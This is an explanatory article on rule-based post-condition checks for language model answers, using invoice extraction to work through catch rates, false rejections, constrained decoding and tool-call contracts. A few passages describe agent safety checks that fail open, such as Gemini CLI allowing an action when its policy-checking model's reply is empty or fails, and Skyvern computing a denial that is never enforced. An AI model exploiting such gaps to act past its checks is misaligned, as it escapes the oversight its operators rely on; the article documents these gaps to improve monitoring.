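# Rule-based checks on language model answers: errors removed and right answers lost

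## What is a post-condition check on a language model's answer?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text or images. Suppose a firm uses one to read invoices that arrive by email and return the total due on each as a number. Before a total reaches the accounts, a line of code checks whether it is negative and rejects it if so. The code has no access to the correct total, so it tests only for a property that correct totals should have.

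A *post-condition check* is code that tests a finished answer against a rule, without asking a model and without a *reference answer* (a known correct answer to compare with). For example, a check might require the total read from an invoice to be positive. This stops some misreadings, such as when the model mistakes a stray hyphen before the amount for a minus sign. It does not stop a total of 7,152 where the invoice has 71,522, since both are positive. The rule also rejects right answers if a few credit notes are mixed in with the invoices, because a credit note records money a supplier gives back and may correctly have a negative total. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) lists the meaning of signs on credit notes among the high-priority things to test in any system that reads such documents. Whether the rule is worth having depends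 on how many errors it stops and how many right answers it rejects.

### Where the idea comes from

C. A. R. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* proposed a notation for stating what a program does. P {Q} R means that if the assertion P is true before the program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition. R, which Hoare called a description of the result, was later named the postcondition.

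The post-condition R usually describes general properties of the result rather than particular values. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction and ends with a quotient q and a remainder r. R requires that x = r + y × q and that r is less than y. We can therefore check an answer to 7 divided by 2 without already knowing the correct one. "3, remainder 1" passes because 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and 1 is less than 2. "2, remainder 3" fails because 3 is not less than 2, even though 3 + 2 × 2 = 7.

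Hoare wanted programmers to prove R from the text of the program, once, for every input. Design by contract, which the software engineer Bertrand Meyer built into the programming language Eiffel, made such assertions part of everyday code. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compares a routine to a courier who promises delivery within four hours, provided that the parcel weighs no more than five kilograms. A routine that adds a child to a node in a tree must leave the node with exactly one more child. Developers can switch on monitoring, which tests these postconditions as the program runs. Meyer holds that a failed postcondition always means a bug in the routine, so the main use of monitoring is debugging. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, found that developers at Microsoft also used assertions to locate errors, running them in overnight tests and removing the slower ones before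 the code went to customers.

### What changes when the program is a language model

Removing the checks before delivery makes sense if code, once fixed, stays fixed, but a language model's behaviour varies from run to run and with its input. One reason the classical methods do not carry over directly, according to *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), is that the instructions are prompts rather than types and the execution is partly random. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that when a program calls a language model, the post-condition "never holds by construction; it holds only where the program checks it".

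A failed check therefore means something different than it did for Meyer, for whom a violation led the programmer to a faulty routine. When a model returns −71,522 for an ordinary invoice, there is no line of code to correct. The developer can reword the prompt or switch models, but the next answer may still be wrong, so the check has to stay on for as long as the model is in use. A failure indicates only that one answer is unreliable, and the credit note shows that even this is only probable. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), which adapted program assertions to machine learning, allows for this uncertainty. It defines a model assertion as a function of a model's input and output that indicates when errors "may be occurring", such as a function that triggers when an object in a video rapidly changes from one class to another.

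The rules also tend to be weaker. For any x and positive y, only one pair of q and r passes Hoare's division rule, but a rule that a total must be non-negative lets through countless wrong totals. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) calls a condition that captures everything a program should do a full post-condition, and one that captures only part of it a partial post-condition. Its example of a partial post-condition is that a sorted list must be as long as the original. Partial conditions are easier to write but catch fewer errors.

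In practice developers check a lot, but mostly for form. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems (programs in which a model chooses actions) where the code calls a language model. At 82 percent of them, the code ran checks both before and after the call. To judge whether these were the right checks, the researchers had an AI agent work out what each call should guarantee from a description of its job, without seeing the code, and human reviewers went over the results. By that standard, 72 percent of the expected post-conditions were missing or fell short in some way, though other analysts might have expected slightly different ones. The counts of what programs do after a call also suggest that such checks are often missing. Weng and colleagues found 557 constraints that extract or tidy the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but 114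 that test whether a value lies in an allowed set or range, as the invoice rule does.

### Counting what a filter does

A *filter* is one or more post-condition checks together with the decision to withhold any answer that fails. A check can run without being part of a filter. Weng and colleagues found such a policy check in Skyvern, an open-source agent that operates a web browser. The check computes a denial, but the code that carries out the action never reads it.

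Suppose that the firm's filter contains several rules, and that the firm tries it on 1,000 documents whose correct totals it already knows. The model gets 900 of them right. Every answer then falls into one of four cells:

| | Passed and released | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 882 | 18 (false rejections) | 900 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

Six measures come out of these counts.

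| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | Share of wrong answers that the filter rejects | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| False rejection rate (f) | Share of right answers that the filter rejects | 18 of 900, or 2% |
| Precision | Share of released answers that are right | 882 of 942, or 93.6% |
| Coverage | Share of questions for which the system releases an answer | 942 of 1,000, or 94.2% |
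| Yield | Share of all questions that end with a right answer released | 882 of 1,000, or 88.2% |
| Block precision | Share of rejected answers (or, for an agent, rejected actions) that really were wrong | 40 of 58, or 69.0% |

Without the filter, precision and yield would both be 90 percent. The filter raises precision to 93.6 percent but lowers yield to 88.2 percent, so reporting only precision hides the loss of right answers. The false rejection rate can mislead too. It is only 2 percent, but the 18 right answers rejected make up almost a third of everything the filter rejected, because the model produces nine right answers for every wrong one.

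More familiar terms are ambiguous here. A "false positive" could be a right answer that the filter rejects or a wrong answer that it lets through, depending on whether "positive" means rejecting an answer or passing it. "Recall" could mean the 40 percent of wrong answers caught or the 98 percent of right answers passed. Even "precision" needs a definition, since an engineer who treats the filter as an error detector would give the figure as 69.0 percent.

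### What can follow a rejection

When an answer fails the check, the system can give no answer, ask the model again, pass the question to a person, or fall back to another method. Meyer described similar choices for ordinary programs. A routine that fails can restore a consistent state and try again, or it can give up and report the failure to the code that called it, which he named "organized panic". One of his examples combines the two by asking a user for a whole number, allowing five attempts, and failing if none succeeds.

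Giving no answer does not have to count as a failure. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), which presents a method for writing contracts for companies' AI agents, includes qualified abstention and escalation among the outcomes that can satisfy a contract.

There are two ways to ask the model again after an answer fails. *Resampling* repeats the request without telling the model what failed, which may produce a better answer by chance. *Re-prompting with feedback* tells the model which rule its answer broke. The contract layer in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Dinu et al., 2025) makes repeated attempts and automatically tries to steer the model towards output that meets the contract.

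*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from OCBC, a bank in Singapore, for approving values that a model has extracted from financial documents. The system combines rules such as "net plus tax equals gross" with other evidence to produce a learned score, and sends values with low scores to a person for review. Jin and colleagues consider a wrong value approved automatically to be a financial or compliance error, and a correct value sent to review "only a small efficiency cost". But in their tests, people would have had to review 28 to 51 percent of values to keep the error rate among approved values at 10 percent or less.

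Falling back means using another method to get the same result, perhaps an older program that reads invoices from fixed templates. Meyer mentions an early version of the idea, Brian Randell's 1975 proposal for "recovery blocks", which keep alternate implementations of a routine for use when the main one fails.

The choice among these options determines how many right answers are lost to false rejections. If the firm gives no answer, all 18 wrongly rejected answers in the example are lost permanently. If a clerk reads the 58 rejected documents and gets every total right, the firm recovers those 18 and corrects the 40 totals that the model had wrong, which raises yield to 94.0 percent. But clerks make mistakes. Lonkar asks evaluators to count the cases in which a reviewer needlessly changes correct output, and each of those would still be a missed answer. A fallback method recovers only those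 of the 18 that it answers correctly.

Asking the model again is less dependable. A rule that rejects a correct −120 on a credit note will reject it on every later attempt, and a model told that totals must not be negative may well return 120, which passes but is wrong. A second attempt helps more when the rule rejected a right answer for its form, such as a total written in words, because the model can then return the same answer in a form that passes. Giving no answer is the only option that turns every false rejection into a missed answer. The other options can still lead to a right answer, but they take time and money and sometimes introduce a new error.

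Some programs do none of these things and let the bad reply through. Weng and colleagues counted 146 gaps of this kind, where the code handles an invalid reply by substituting a default or continuing as if nothing had failed. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional safety step that uses a model to check whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code allows the action.

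### Graders and LLM checkers

A grader compares an answer with a reference answer. Developers rely on graders in training and testing, where they have collected correct answers beforehand. A firm using the model has no reference answer, because it would not ask for a total it already had. The two-by-two table needs both the filter, which sorts answers into passed and rejected, and the grader, which sorts them into right and wrong by comparing them with known totals. A firm can therefore run a filter without reference answers, but it needs them to measure the filter's catch rate and false rejection rate.

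Lonkar separates the two in the same way. Annotators record the true value of each field and where it appears on the page. Consistency checks, such as whether revenue minus expenses equals the stated operating profit, are recorded separately, because figures can agree by coincidence even when one of them has no support on the page.

A check that has no reference answer can still compare the model's answer with the question and the source document. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that searches the original invoice for the amount the model extracted, and treats an amount that appears nowhere in it as the strongest possible sign of an invented value. This check requires the invoice, but nobody has to work out the correct amount in advance.

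An *LLM checker* is a language model that accepts or rejects answers, either its own or another model's. When a model judges whether its own answer is right, this is called *self-verification*. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used rules and then an LLM checker to clean a set of machine-written question pairs. A rule-based filter first tested properties such as character count, similarity to the original question and leftover placeholders. A language model then judged the remaining pairs on conditions that string comparison cannot test, such as whether the ambiguous question in a pair really had several interpretations.

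Fixed code returns the same verdict on the same text every time. An LLM checker can take meaning into account, but its verdict is also a model output, and can be trusted only as far as something else checks it. An LLM checker also doesn't always have more information than fixed code. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* points out that a judge that reads only the answer cannot notice that a value is missing from the source.

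Code that runs after a model's reply can look like a post-condition check when it only reads a judgement the model has made. Weng and colleagues give the example of STORM, an open-source system that researches and writes articles. STORM prompts a model to screen each topic a user proposes, answering "Yes." if the topic is suitable and "No.", with a reason, if it is not. The code then tests only whether the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model writes a lower-case "no" or words its refusal differently.

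## What can a rule test, and what can it not?

Suppose that the firm now wants more than the total from each invoice. One supplier's invoice has two lines, a discount of 2,500 and tax at 10 percent. The model fills in the fields that the firm asked for and gets every one right:

| Field | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Supplier's tax number | 48220719 |
| Invoice date | 3 March 2026 |
| Due date | 2 April 2026 |
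| Currency | EUR |
| Line amounts | 40,000 and 27,520 |
| Net amount | 65,020 |
| Tax rate | 0.10 |
| Tax | 6,502 |
| Total due | 71,522 |

The two lines add up to 67,520, and the discount reduces this to the net amount of 65,020. The firm did not ask for discounts, so the answer has no field for one.

Six kinds of rule can test this answer. Some need only the answer itself, while others also need a database, the invoice or a second way to get the same figure.

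### Format and schema

The model returns the fields in JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a name. A parser reads the text, and a validator compares the result with a schema, which lists the required fields and how they nest. Together they catch a reply that breaks off halfway, an answer with no total, or a paragraph in place of the fields. They accept the invoice answer, but they would also accept it with a wrong total, such as 7,152.

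A right answer can fail a rule-based check because of its formatting. Some models put JSON between Markdown code fences (rows of backticks that mark a block of code), and a strict parser then rejects the whole reply. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a test of small models on tool calls, strips the fences and keeps only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing one. It reports validity both with and without this repair. A stray comma can also make a parser reject a reply. In *ExtractBench* (2026), Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google extract data from 35 PDF documents. Of the 103 attempts that produced no valid output, 31 failed because of a comma before a closing brace, which JavaScript allows but strict JSON does not. These failures don't show whether the extracted values were right.

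### Types, ranges and permitted values

The code can next test each field on its own. The total must be a non-negative number, and the currency must be on a list. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) requires a tax rate between 0 and 1. Peppol, a network for exchanging electronic invoices, forbids negative item prices. These rules catch gross misreadings, such as a date in the currency field, but they accept any plausible number.

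A rule can reject a correct value because of its format. A model that writes 10 for a tax rate of 10 percent has read the rate correctly but fails a rule that expects it in a different format. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five small models a receipt to read, and two of them returned prices as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98", where the schema required the number 4.98. Converting such text to a number before testing it avoids these false rejections.

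A list of permitted values can also leave out the right answer. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) considers programs in which a model must pick a tool, or none if none applies. If the list holds ten tool names but no entry for "no tool", it excludes the right answer to every question that needs no tool. The firm would make the same mistake if its currency list left out Swiss francs and a Swiss supplier sent an invoice in francs.

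### Existence in a registry or database

A range rule can confirm that a tax number has eight digits, but not that any company holds it. To check that a company does, the code looks the number up in the firm's supplier database or an official register. Lookup catches identifiers that a model has made up. In one example from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), a model called a function named "todo.complete", which was not one of its tools. Citation lookup tools catch made-up references in the same way.

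The supplier's correct number fails if the supplier is new and not yet on the register, or if the register is offline and the code treats the lack of a reply as a missing entry. A wrong number passes if it belongs to someone else on the register. This is most likely with the firm's own tax number, which often appears on the same page as the supplier's.

### Presence in the source text

The code can also search the invoice for the value the model returned. The system in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* does this in three ways. An exact match gives the most confidence. Where the formatting differs, a fuzzy match scores how similar the two strings are. The third search looks for the value near a label such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:". The label matters because an invoice contains many amounts. If the model returned the net amount, 65,020, as the total, an exact search would find it on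 the page, and only its position would show that it was the wrong figure.

Numbers are hard to search for reliably. An invoice may print the total as "71.522,00" or "71 522", so an exact search for "71,522" rejects the right answer. Stripping out the punctuation before comparing helps, but it can also let errors through. The misreading 7,152 becomes "7152", which matches the beginning of "71522" unless the code compares whole numbers.

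Text has the same problem. Chavan compared extracted values with reference answers and at first counted "TechCorp Inc" as wrong because the reference had "TechCorp Inc." with a full stop. Ten of the apparent errors came from such differences, and 13 real errors remained after Chavan's code ignored case, spacing and punctuation. That comparison was part of a grader, but a rule that searches the source text for an exact match would also reject right answers over such differences. It would also reject a right answer that isn't in the source word for word, such as a sum the model calculated.

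### Agreement between fields

Rules of this kind compare parts of the answer with each other. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* suggests that line items should sum to the subtotal, that tax and total should reconcile, and that the invoice date should precede the due date. Code that requires the due date to be later than the invoice date rejects an invoice payable on the day of issue. Peppol's rule for invoicing periods allows the start and end dates to be equal.

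Suppose the firm requires the line amounts plus tax to equal the total. On this invoice they come to 74,022, so the code rejects the correct total of 71,522. The difference is the discount of 2,500. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* allows the two sides of such an equation to differ by 0.5 percent, to absorb rounding, but the discount is far larger. The tolerance also lets some errors through. On a total of 71,522 it comes to about 358, so the code would accept 71,252, which has two digits swapped.

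The correct rule is in the electronic invoicing rules on anskaffelser.dev, a Norwegian public procurement site. The total before tax must equal the line amounts plus any charges and minus any allowances, such as discounts, that apply to the whole invoice. To use this rule, the firm has to add a discount field, which the model can misread. If the model reads the total correctly but misses the discount, the rule rejects a correct total. When an agreement rule fails, at least one of the fields it compares is wrong, but it may not be the total.

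*Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* skips any equation with a missing field. This avoids rejecting a correct total because another field is missing, but an answer can also pass because the model left out the figure that would have exposed the error.

It is harder to establish how often right and wrong answers satisfy such equations. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) found that a commercial extractor got 94 percent of fields right and passed 93 percent of consistency checks, such as net plus tax plus rounding equals gross. Because the first figure counts fields and the second counts checks, calculating a catch rate or a false rejection rate would require knowing which checks failed on which answers.

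### Recomputation or execution

Figures that all come from the model can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the net amount is 65,020, and the model misreads the tax as 6,052 and gives a total of 71,072. A check that the net amount and tax add up to the total would pass. Recomputation catches the error because the code calculates the tax itself. It applies the rate from an official table to the net amount, gets 6,502 instead of 6,052, and rejects the answer.

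When the answer is a program, a rule-based check can run it and see whether it crashes or gives the expected output on test cases. It can do the same with the SQL database queries that an analytics agent writes to answer questions. But a query can run without errors and still answer a different question from the one the user asked.

Recomputation rejects a right answer when its own inputs are wrong. If the tax rate rose to 12 percent after an invoice was issued and the table holds only the new rate, the code computes 7,802.40 in tax, although the invoice correctly charges 6,502. Execution can reject a correct program because the test machine lacks a library or stops the program too early.

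### Necessary and sufficient rules

A rule is *necessary* for correctness if every right answer satisfies it, and *sufficient* if every answer that satisfies it is right. If implemented without fault, a necessary rule has a false rejection rate of zero and a sufficient rule has a catch rate of 100 percent. Hoare's division rule is both, so it can replace a reference answer.

Most practical rules are only usually true of right answers. Totals are usually positive, suppliers are usually in the database, and line amounts plus tax usually equal the total. A developer can often make such a rule true of every right answer by adding a condition, for example that the total must be non-negative unless the document is a credit note. The code must then identify credit notes, and if it relies on the model for that, the identification can be wrong too. This makes "implemented without fault" a hard requirement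 to meet. The Norwegian rule may hold for every valid invoice, but the firm's code may still reject some right totals because it works from fields that a model extracted.

Almost no practical rule is sufficient to show that an answer is right, and adding more rules does not necessarily help. For example, the supplier's email might also contain an earlier draft of the invoice, from before the two companies agreed on the discount. The draft has the same two lines, tax of 6,752 and a total of 74,272. If the model reads the draft by mistake, its answer is valid JSON with sensible values and a real supplier. The total appears in the source beside the right label. The lines and tax add up to the total, and the tax is exactly 10 percent of the net amount. This wrong answer passes all six families of rules, including the crude rule about line amounts that rejects the right answer. Passing shows only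 that an answer has the properties the rules test, and none of these rules tests whether the model read the right document.

### Forcing the format in advance

Developers can now prevent most format errors instead of catching them. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, then selects one based on those probabilities. *Constrained decoding* sets the probability of any token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one. The model then cannot write a quotation mark where the schema requires a number, for example.

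Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that removing tokens that break a constraint cannot make the right answer less likely, provided that the right answer satisfies the constraint and the prompt and reasoning stay the same. At each step, the decoder divides the probability of each permitted token by their total. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of writing the right answer but, at one step towards it, gives 20 percent probability to tokens that break the format. Removing those tokens raises the chance of the right answer to 75 percent (60 divided by 0.8). If the model would never have broken the format, nothing changes. If the constraint excludes the right answer, that answer's probability drops to zero. As with a rule applied afterwards, the constraint must be one that every right answer satisfies.

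Nguyen and colleagues also tested six models on joining the last letters of the names in a list. With the prompt and reasoning held fixed, constraints on the format and on which answers could be valid raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points.

With constrained decoding, a schema check after generation has little left to catch. In Chavan's test, the share of outputs that fitted the schema ranged from 79 to 100 percent without constrained decoding and was 100 percent for all five models with it. The constraint also corrected the receipt prices, which the models had read correctly but written as text. It could not make a model understand the task. One task required two function calls, a web search and an email. The smallest model made only the search without the constraint, and the constraint did not change this because the schema required only one call. Another model made both calls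 under one of the constrained decoders, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

As this last case shows, forcing the format can hide a failure. A malformed reply sometimes means that the model could not do the task, but constrained decoding produces a well-formed reply instead, which a schema check will accept.

Larger models make fewer format errors to begin with, but they still get values wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from text, transcribed documents and meeting transcripts. On text, the most accurate model's output fitted the schema 97 percent of the time, but only 83 percent of its values were right. Values had to match the reference answer exactly, which exaggerates the gap somewhat, since "USA" was marked wrong where the reference had "United States". But many errors were real, such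 as a target age of "25 to 35" where the people in the meeting had said 15 to 35. For three models tested on the meeting transcripts, enforcing the schema during generation changed the share of right values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

Results on tool calls are similar. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested schema enforcement on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments. Enforcing the schema changed accuracy by 0.0 points for the Llama and Mistral models, which already produced valid calls every time.

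Format checks are still worth keeping for large or unusual schemas. When Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 extractions using the providers' own constrained modes, the share of valid output fell from 51 to 37 percent. All three providers refused the schema for résumés, though the models had produced valid output for 62 percent of résumés when the schema was in the prompt. The providers may have raised their limits since then, but a parser takes almost no compute to run.

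### Letting experts write the rules

Once the format is correct, the remaining errors are in the content, and writing rules about content requires knowledge of the field. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small language in which experts can write such rules without much programming experience. The expert first defines predicates in plain English. For Singapore's railway regulations, InRailway(x) means that a person x is on railway premises, and ChewGum(x) means that x consumes or tries to consume chewing gum. The expert then joins them into the if–then rule InRailway(x) ⇒ ¬ChewGum(x), or "no one on railway premises is chewing gum".

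RvLLM applies the rule in two stages. A language model converts the text into predicates, for example that Alex is on a train and is chewing gum. Ordinary code then applies the rules to these predicates and reports any contradiction. If the rules imply a new fact instead, the program can query the original model about that fact and compare its reply. Because a model does the conversion, RvLLM as a whole is not strictly a post-condition check, and its verdicts depend on how accurate the conversion is.

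A research scientist took three days to write rules for 31 of the 53 regulations. Zhang and colleagues then tested 13 models on 304 short scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. They counted a violation as found if either the model or RvLLM reported it. GPT-4.1 missed 42 percent of the violations alone and 19 percent with RvLLM, so RvLLM caught about 55 percent of the model's misses. It also added one false alarm. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, RvLLM caught about 80 percent of the misses but raised false alarms on 17 percent of the safe scenarios, all of which the model alone had judged correctly. That is about four of only 24 safe scenarios, too few for a reliable false rejection rate.

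In two further tests, RvLLM missed wrong answers and flagged right ones. For school-level inequality problems, Zhang and colleagues wrote rules against three common mistakes. One small model got 23 problems wrong. Fifteen of its errors were of those three kinds, and RvLLM found 12 of them. The other eight errors broke no rule. In a test on comparing numbers, RvLLM flagged ten answers by another model, but seven were right, a block precision of 30 percent. In those seven cases, either the reading model had missed something or the original model had answered the follow-up question wrongly. For a task like this, a line of code that compares the two numbers directly would be simpler and more reliable.

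### Conditions on tool calls

An agent's mistakes can do harm before it gives a final answer, so some systems apply rules at each step. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a contract in Hoare's notation, with a pre-condition and a post-condition. The program keeps a store of verified facts. The pre-condition guards against the model's mistakes in making a call. It lists what the store must contain before the agent may call the tool, such as a location for a weather service. The post-condition guards against bad results from the tool by setting out what a result must look like before the program adds it to the store. If a result fails, the program discards it and tries the next suitable tool.

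On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks that use real online services, the contracts rejected 29.4 percent of all tool calls:

| Reason for rejection | Share of all tool calls |
|---|---|
| **Pre-conditions** | **17.6%** |
| Invented value or identifier | 8.4% |
| Wrong schema or format | 5.1% |
| Missing earlier step | 4.1% |
| **Post-conditions** | **11.8%** |
| Empty result | 6.3% |
| Result does not meet the request's constraints | 3.7% |
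| Inconsistent update to the stored facts | 1.8% |

An appendix to *ToolGate* describes the 17.6 percent as a share of all rejections. That cannot be right, because the two main figures would then add up to 100 percent, and they do not. Their actual shares of rejections are about 60 and 40 percent.

Liu and colleagues did not count how many of the rejections in the table were mistaken, so the false rejection rate and the block precision are unknown. One rejection in their worked example is doubtful. A user asks what the weather is like in New York, and the first service returns 72 degrees and sunny. The program rejects this because the post-condition also requires humidity, which the user had not mentioned. The rule against empty results is usually right, but a search for overdue invoices should return nothing when every customer has paid.

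Even so, the checks helped overall. With GPT-5.2 as the model, the average success rate over three groups of tasks was 57.0 percent with the full system, 52.5 percent without pre-conditions and 46.2 percent without post-conditions. After the doubtful rejection in the weather example, the program called a second service, which supplied the same temperature along with the humidity. But if no other tool passes, the program stops and reports failure, so the user can lose a right answer because of an unnecessary requirement.

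## When does a filter gain more than it loses?

A filter removes some wrong answers and some right ones. Whether it removes more wrong answers than right ones depends on the catch rate c, the false rejection rate f, and the share p of answers that were right before filtering.

### The formulas for a single pass

The filter passes a share 1 − f of the right answers and a share 1 − c of the wrong ones. The other measures follow from these shares. The last column uses values from the firm's trial on 1,000 documents, where p was 0.9, c was 0.4 and f was 0.02.

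| Measure | Formula | In the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | p(1 − f) | 0.9 × 0.98 = 88.2% |
| Coverage | p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c) | 0.882 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 94.2% |
| Precision | p(1 − f) ÷ coverage | 0.882 ÷ 0.942 = 93.6% |
| Block precision | (1 − p)c ÷ (1 − coverage) | 0.040 ÷ 0.058 = 69.0% |

Yield can't be higher than p, so a single pass never gives the firm more right answers than the model alone would. Asking the model again after a rejection can. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which studies how to divide computing power between attempts and checks, uses the same quantities and counts a missing answer as a failure, so by its measure filtering a single attempt can't raise the success rate and may lower it.

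The effect on precision is easier to see in odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. Before filtering, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p). As Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows, passing a check multiplies them by a fixed factor:

odds after = odds before × (1 − f) ÷ (1 − c)

In the trial, the odds rose from 9 to 14.7, a factor of 0.98 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.63. This factor is greater than one exactly when c is greater than f, so precision rises whenever the filter rejects a larger share of wrong answers (c) than of right ones (f). If c equals f, the filter does no better than discarding answers at random. If c is smaller than f, the rule still carries information, and Aksu points out that it would become useful if it accepted the answers it now rejects and rejected those it now accepts.

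A filter's c can easily exceed its f without the filter being much use. Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time, and a rule catches 6 percent of wrong answers (c) and rejects 5 percent of right ones (f). Out of 1,000 answers, the rule removes 12 wrong and 40 right, and precision rises from 80.0 to 80.2 percent.

A system can also have high precision because it makes few claims. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) tested how models explain strategy decisions in Formula 1 races, where timing data provides a complete list of the relevant facts. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of six leading models, with 89 percent of its claims correct, but it included only 46 percent of the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, at 82 percent, but included 84 percent of the facts. These figures count single claims rather than whole answers, but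 a filter that withholds too many answers can have high precision for the same reason.

### The same filter on a better model

Suppose a filter catches half of all wrong answers and rejects 5 percent of right ones. A firm runs it on 1,000 answers from a model that is right 80 percent of the time, then on 1,000 from a newer model that is right 98 percent of the time.

| | 80% right | 98% right |
|---|---|---|
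| Wrong answers removed | 100 of 200 | 10 of 20 |
| Right answers removed | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Precision | 80% → 88.4% | 98% → 98.9% |
| Yield | 80% → 76.0% | 98% → 93.1% |
| Coverage | 86.0% | 94.1% |
| Block precision | 71.4% | 16.9% |

The filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.9 in both cases. But it removes five wrong answers for every two right ones with the older model, and almost five right answers for every wrong one with the newer model. It removes equal numbers of right and wrong answers when p = c ÷ (c + f), which is 90.9 percent for this filter. A rule that was worth having when the firm wrote it can therefore stop being worth having as the model improves, even if the rule and its values of c and f stay the same.

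Precision doesn't show this, because it rises in both columns. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure LLM checkers by "verifier gain", which is precision after filtering minus accuracy before. For this filter, the gain would be 8.4 points with the older model and 0.9 points with the newer one. The measure suits their purpose because they ask the model again after each rejection, but it is the wrong measure for a firm that gives no answer after a rejection.

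The catch rate may also fall as the model writing the answers gets stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models tended to carry an early mistake through consistently. The checkers accepted only a slightly larger share of right solutions when the model writing them was stronger.

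These checkers were LLMs, and rules may not follow the same pattern. But rules also depend on errors being visible, and constrained decoding has already cut the catch rate of schema checks by more than half. If the catch rate of the firm's filter fell by the same proportion, from 50 to 12.5 percent, the filter would remove only two or three wrong answers from the newer model's 1,000, while still removing 49 right ones.

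### Adding costs

Losing a right answer and releasing a wrong one are rarely equally bad, but counting the answers removed gives them equal weight. If the filter withholds a correct total, somebody has to type it in, whereas releasing 7,152 instead of 71,522 means the firm underpays a supplier by more than 64,000 euros.

Let b be the value of releasing a right answer and w the harm of releasing a wrong one, both compared with giving no answer. Per question, the filter prevents harm of (1 − p)cw on average and loses value of pfb. It pays when

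(1 − p)cw > pfb

With the older model, the filter breaks even when w is 0.4b, so it is worth using even if a wrong total does only half as much harm as a right one does good. With the newer model, it breaks even at 4.9b. The filter may still be worth keeping, since a wrong payment could easily cost more than five times what a correct reading saves, but the firm now has to show that it does.

The calculation changes if a clerk reads every rejected document. Suppose each review costs r and the clerk always finds the correct total. Reviewing a wrong answer avoids the harm w and adds the value b, while reviewing a right one gains nothing. Review is therefore worthwhile when r is less than block precision times (b + w). That threshold is 71 percent of b + w with the older model and 17 percent with the newer one, for which 49 of the 59 documents the clerk reads need no correction. *A Mathematical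 Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), which models critics that flag false claims, also calculates the precision of a flag and the review burden from false flags.

Using single values for b and w is a simplification. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that can decline to predict, notes that the literature typically treats the cost of rejecting as constant, although it may vary in reality. The harm of an error varies too. Swapping two digits matters more on an invoice for 71,522 euros than on one for 71 euros, so the firm could reasonably apply a strict rule only to large invoices.

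### Chow's reject option

C. K. Chow of IBM studied this problem long before language models, in machines that could decline to identify a pattern, such as a printed character, and leave it for a rescan or a person. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Chow observes that rejection also turns some "would-be correct recognitions" into rejects, so the exchange of errors for rejects is "seldom one for one".

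Chow's rule requires the machine to calculate, for each case, the probability that its best guess is right. The machine rejects the case if that probability is below a threshold, which depends on the values assigned to an error, a rejection and a correct recognition. If a right answer does good b, a wrong answer does harm w, and giving no answer counts as zero, then releasing an answer with probability q of being right is worth qb − (1 − q)w on average. This is positive when q is greater than w ÷ (b + w), which is Chow's threshold. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should release only answers that are more than 90 percent likely to be right.

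*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting this rule in the instructions of tests for language models. For example, the prompt could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90 percent confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points, a right answer gains one and "I don't know" scores zero. Most current tests score "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer, so guessing is always the best strategy on them.

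A rule-based filter sorts answers into two groups without giving each answer its own probability, but Chow's reasoning still applies to each group as a whole. Of the newer model's 59 rejected answers, 49 are right, or 83 percent. Withholding them gains more than it loses if Chow's threshold is above 83 percent, which happens when w is more than 4.9b, the same break-even point as before.

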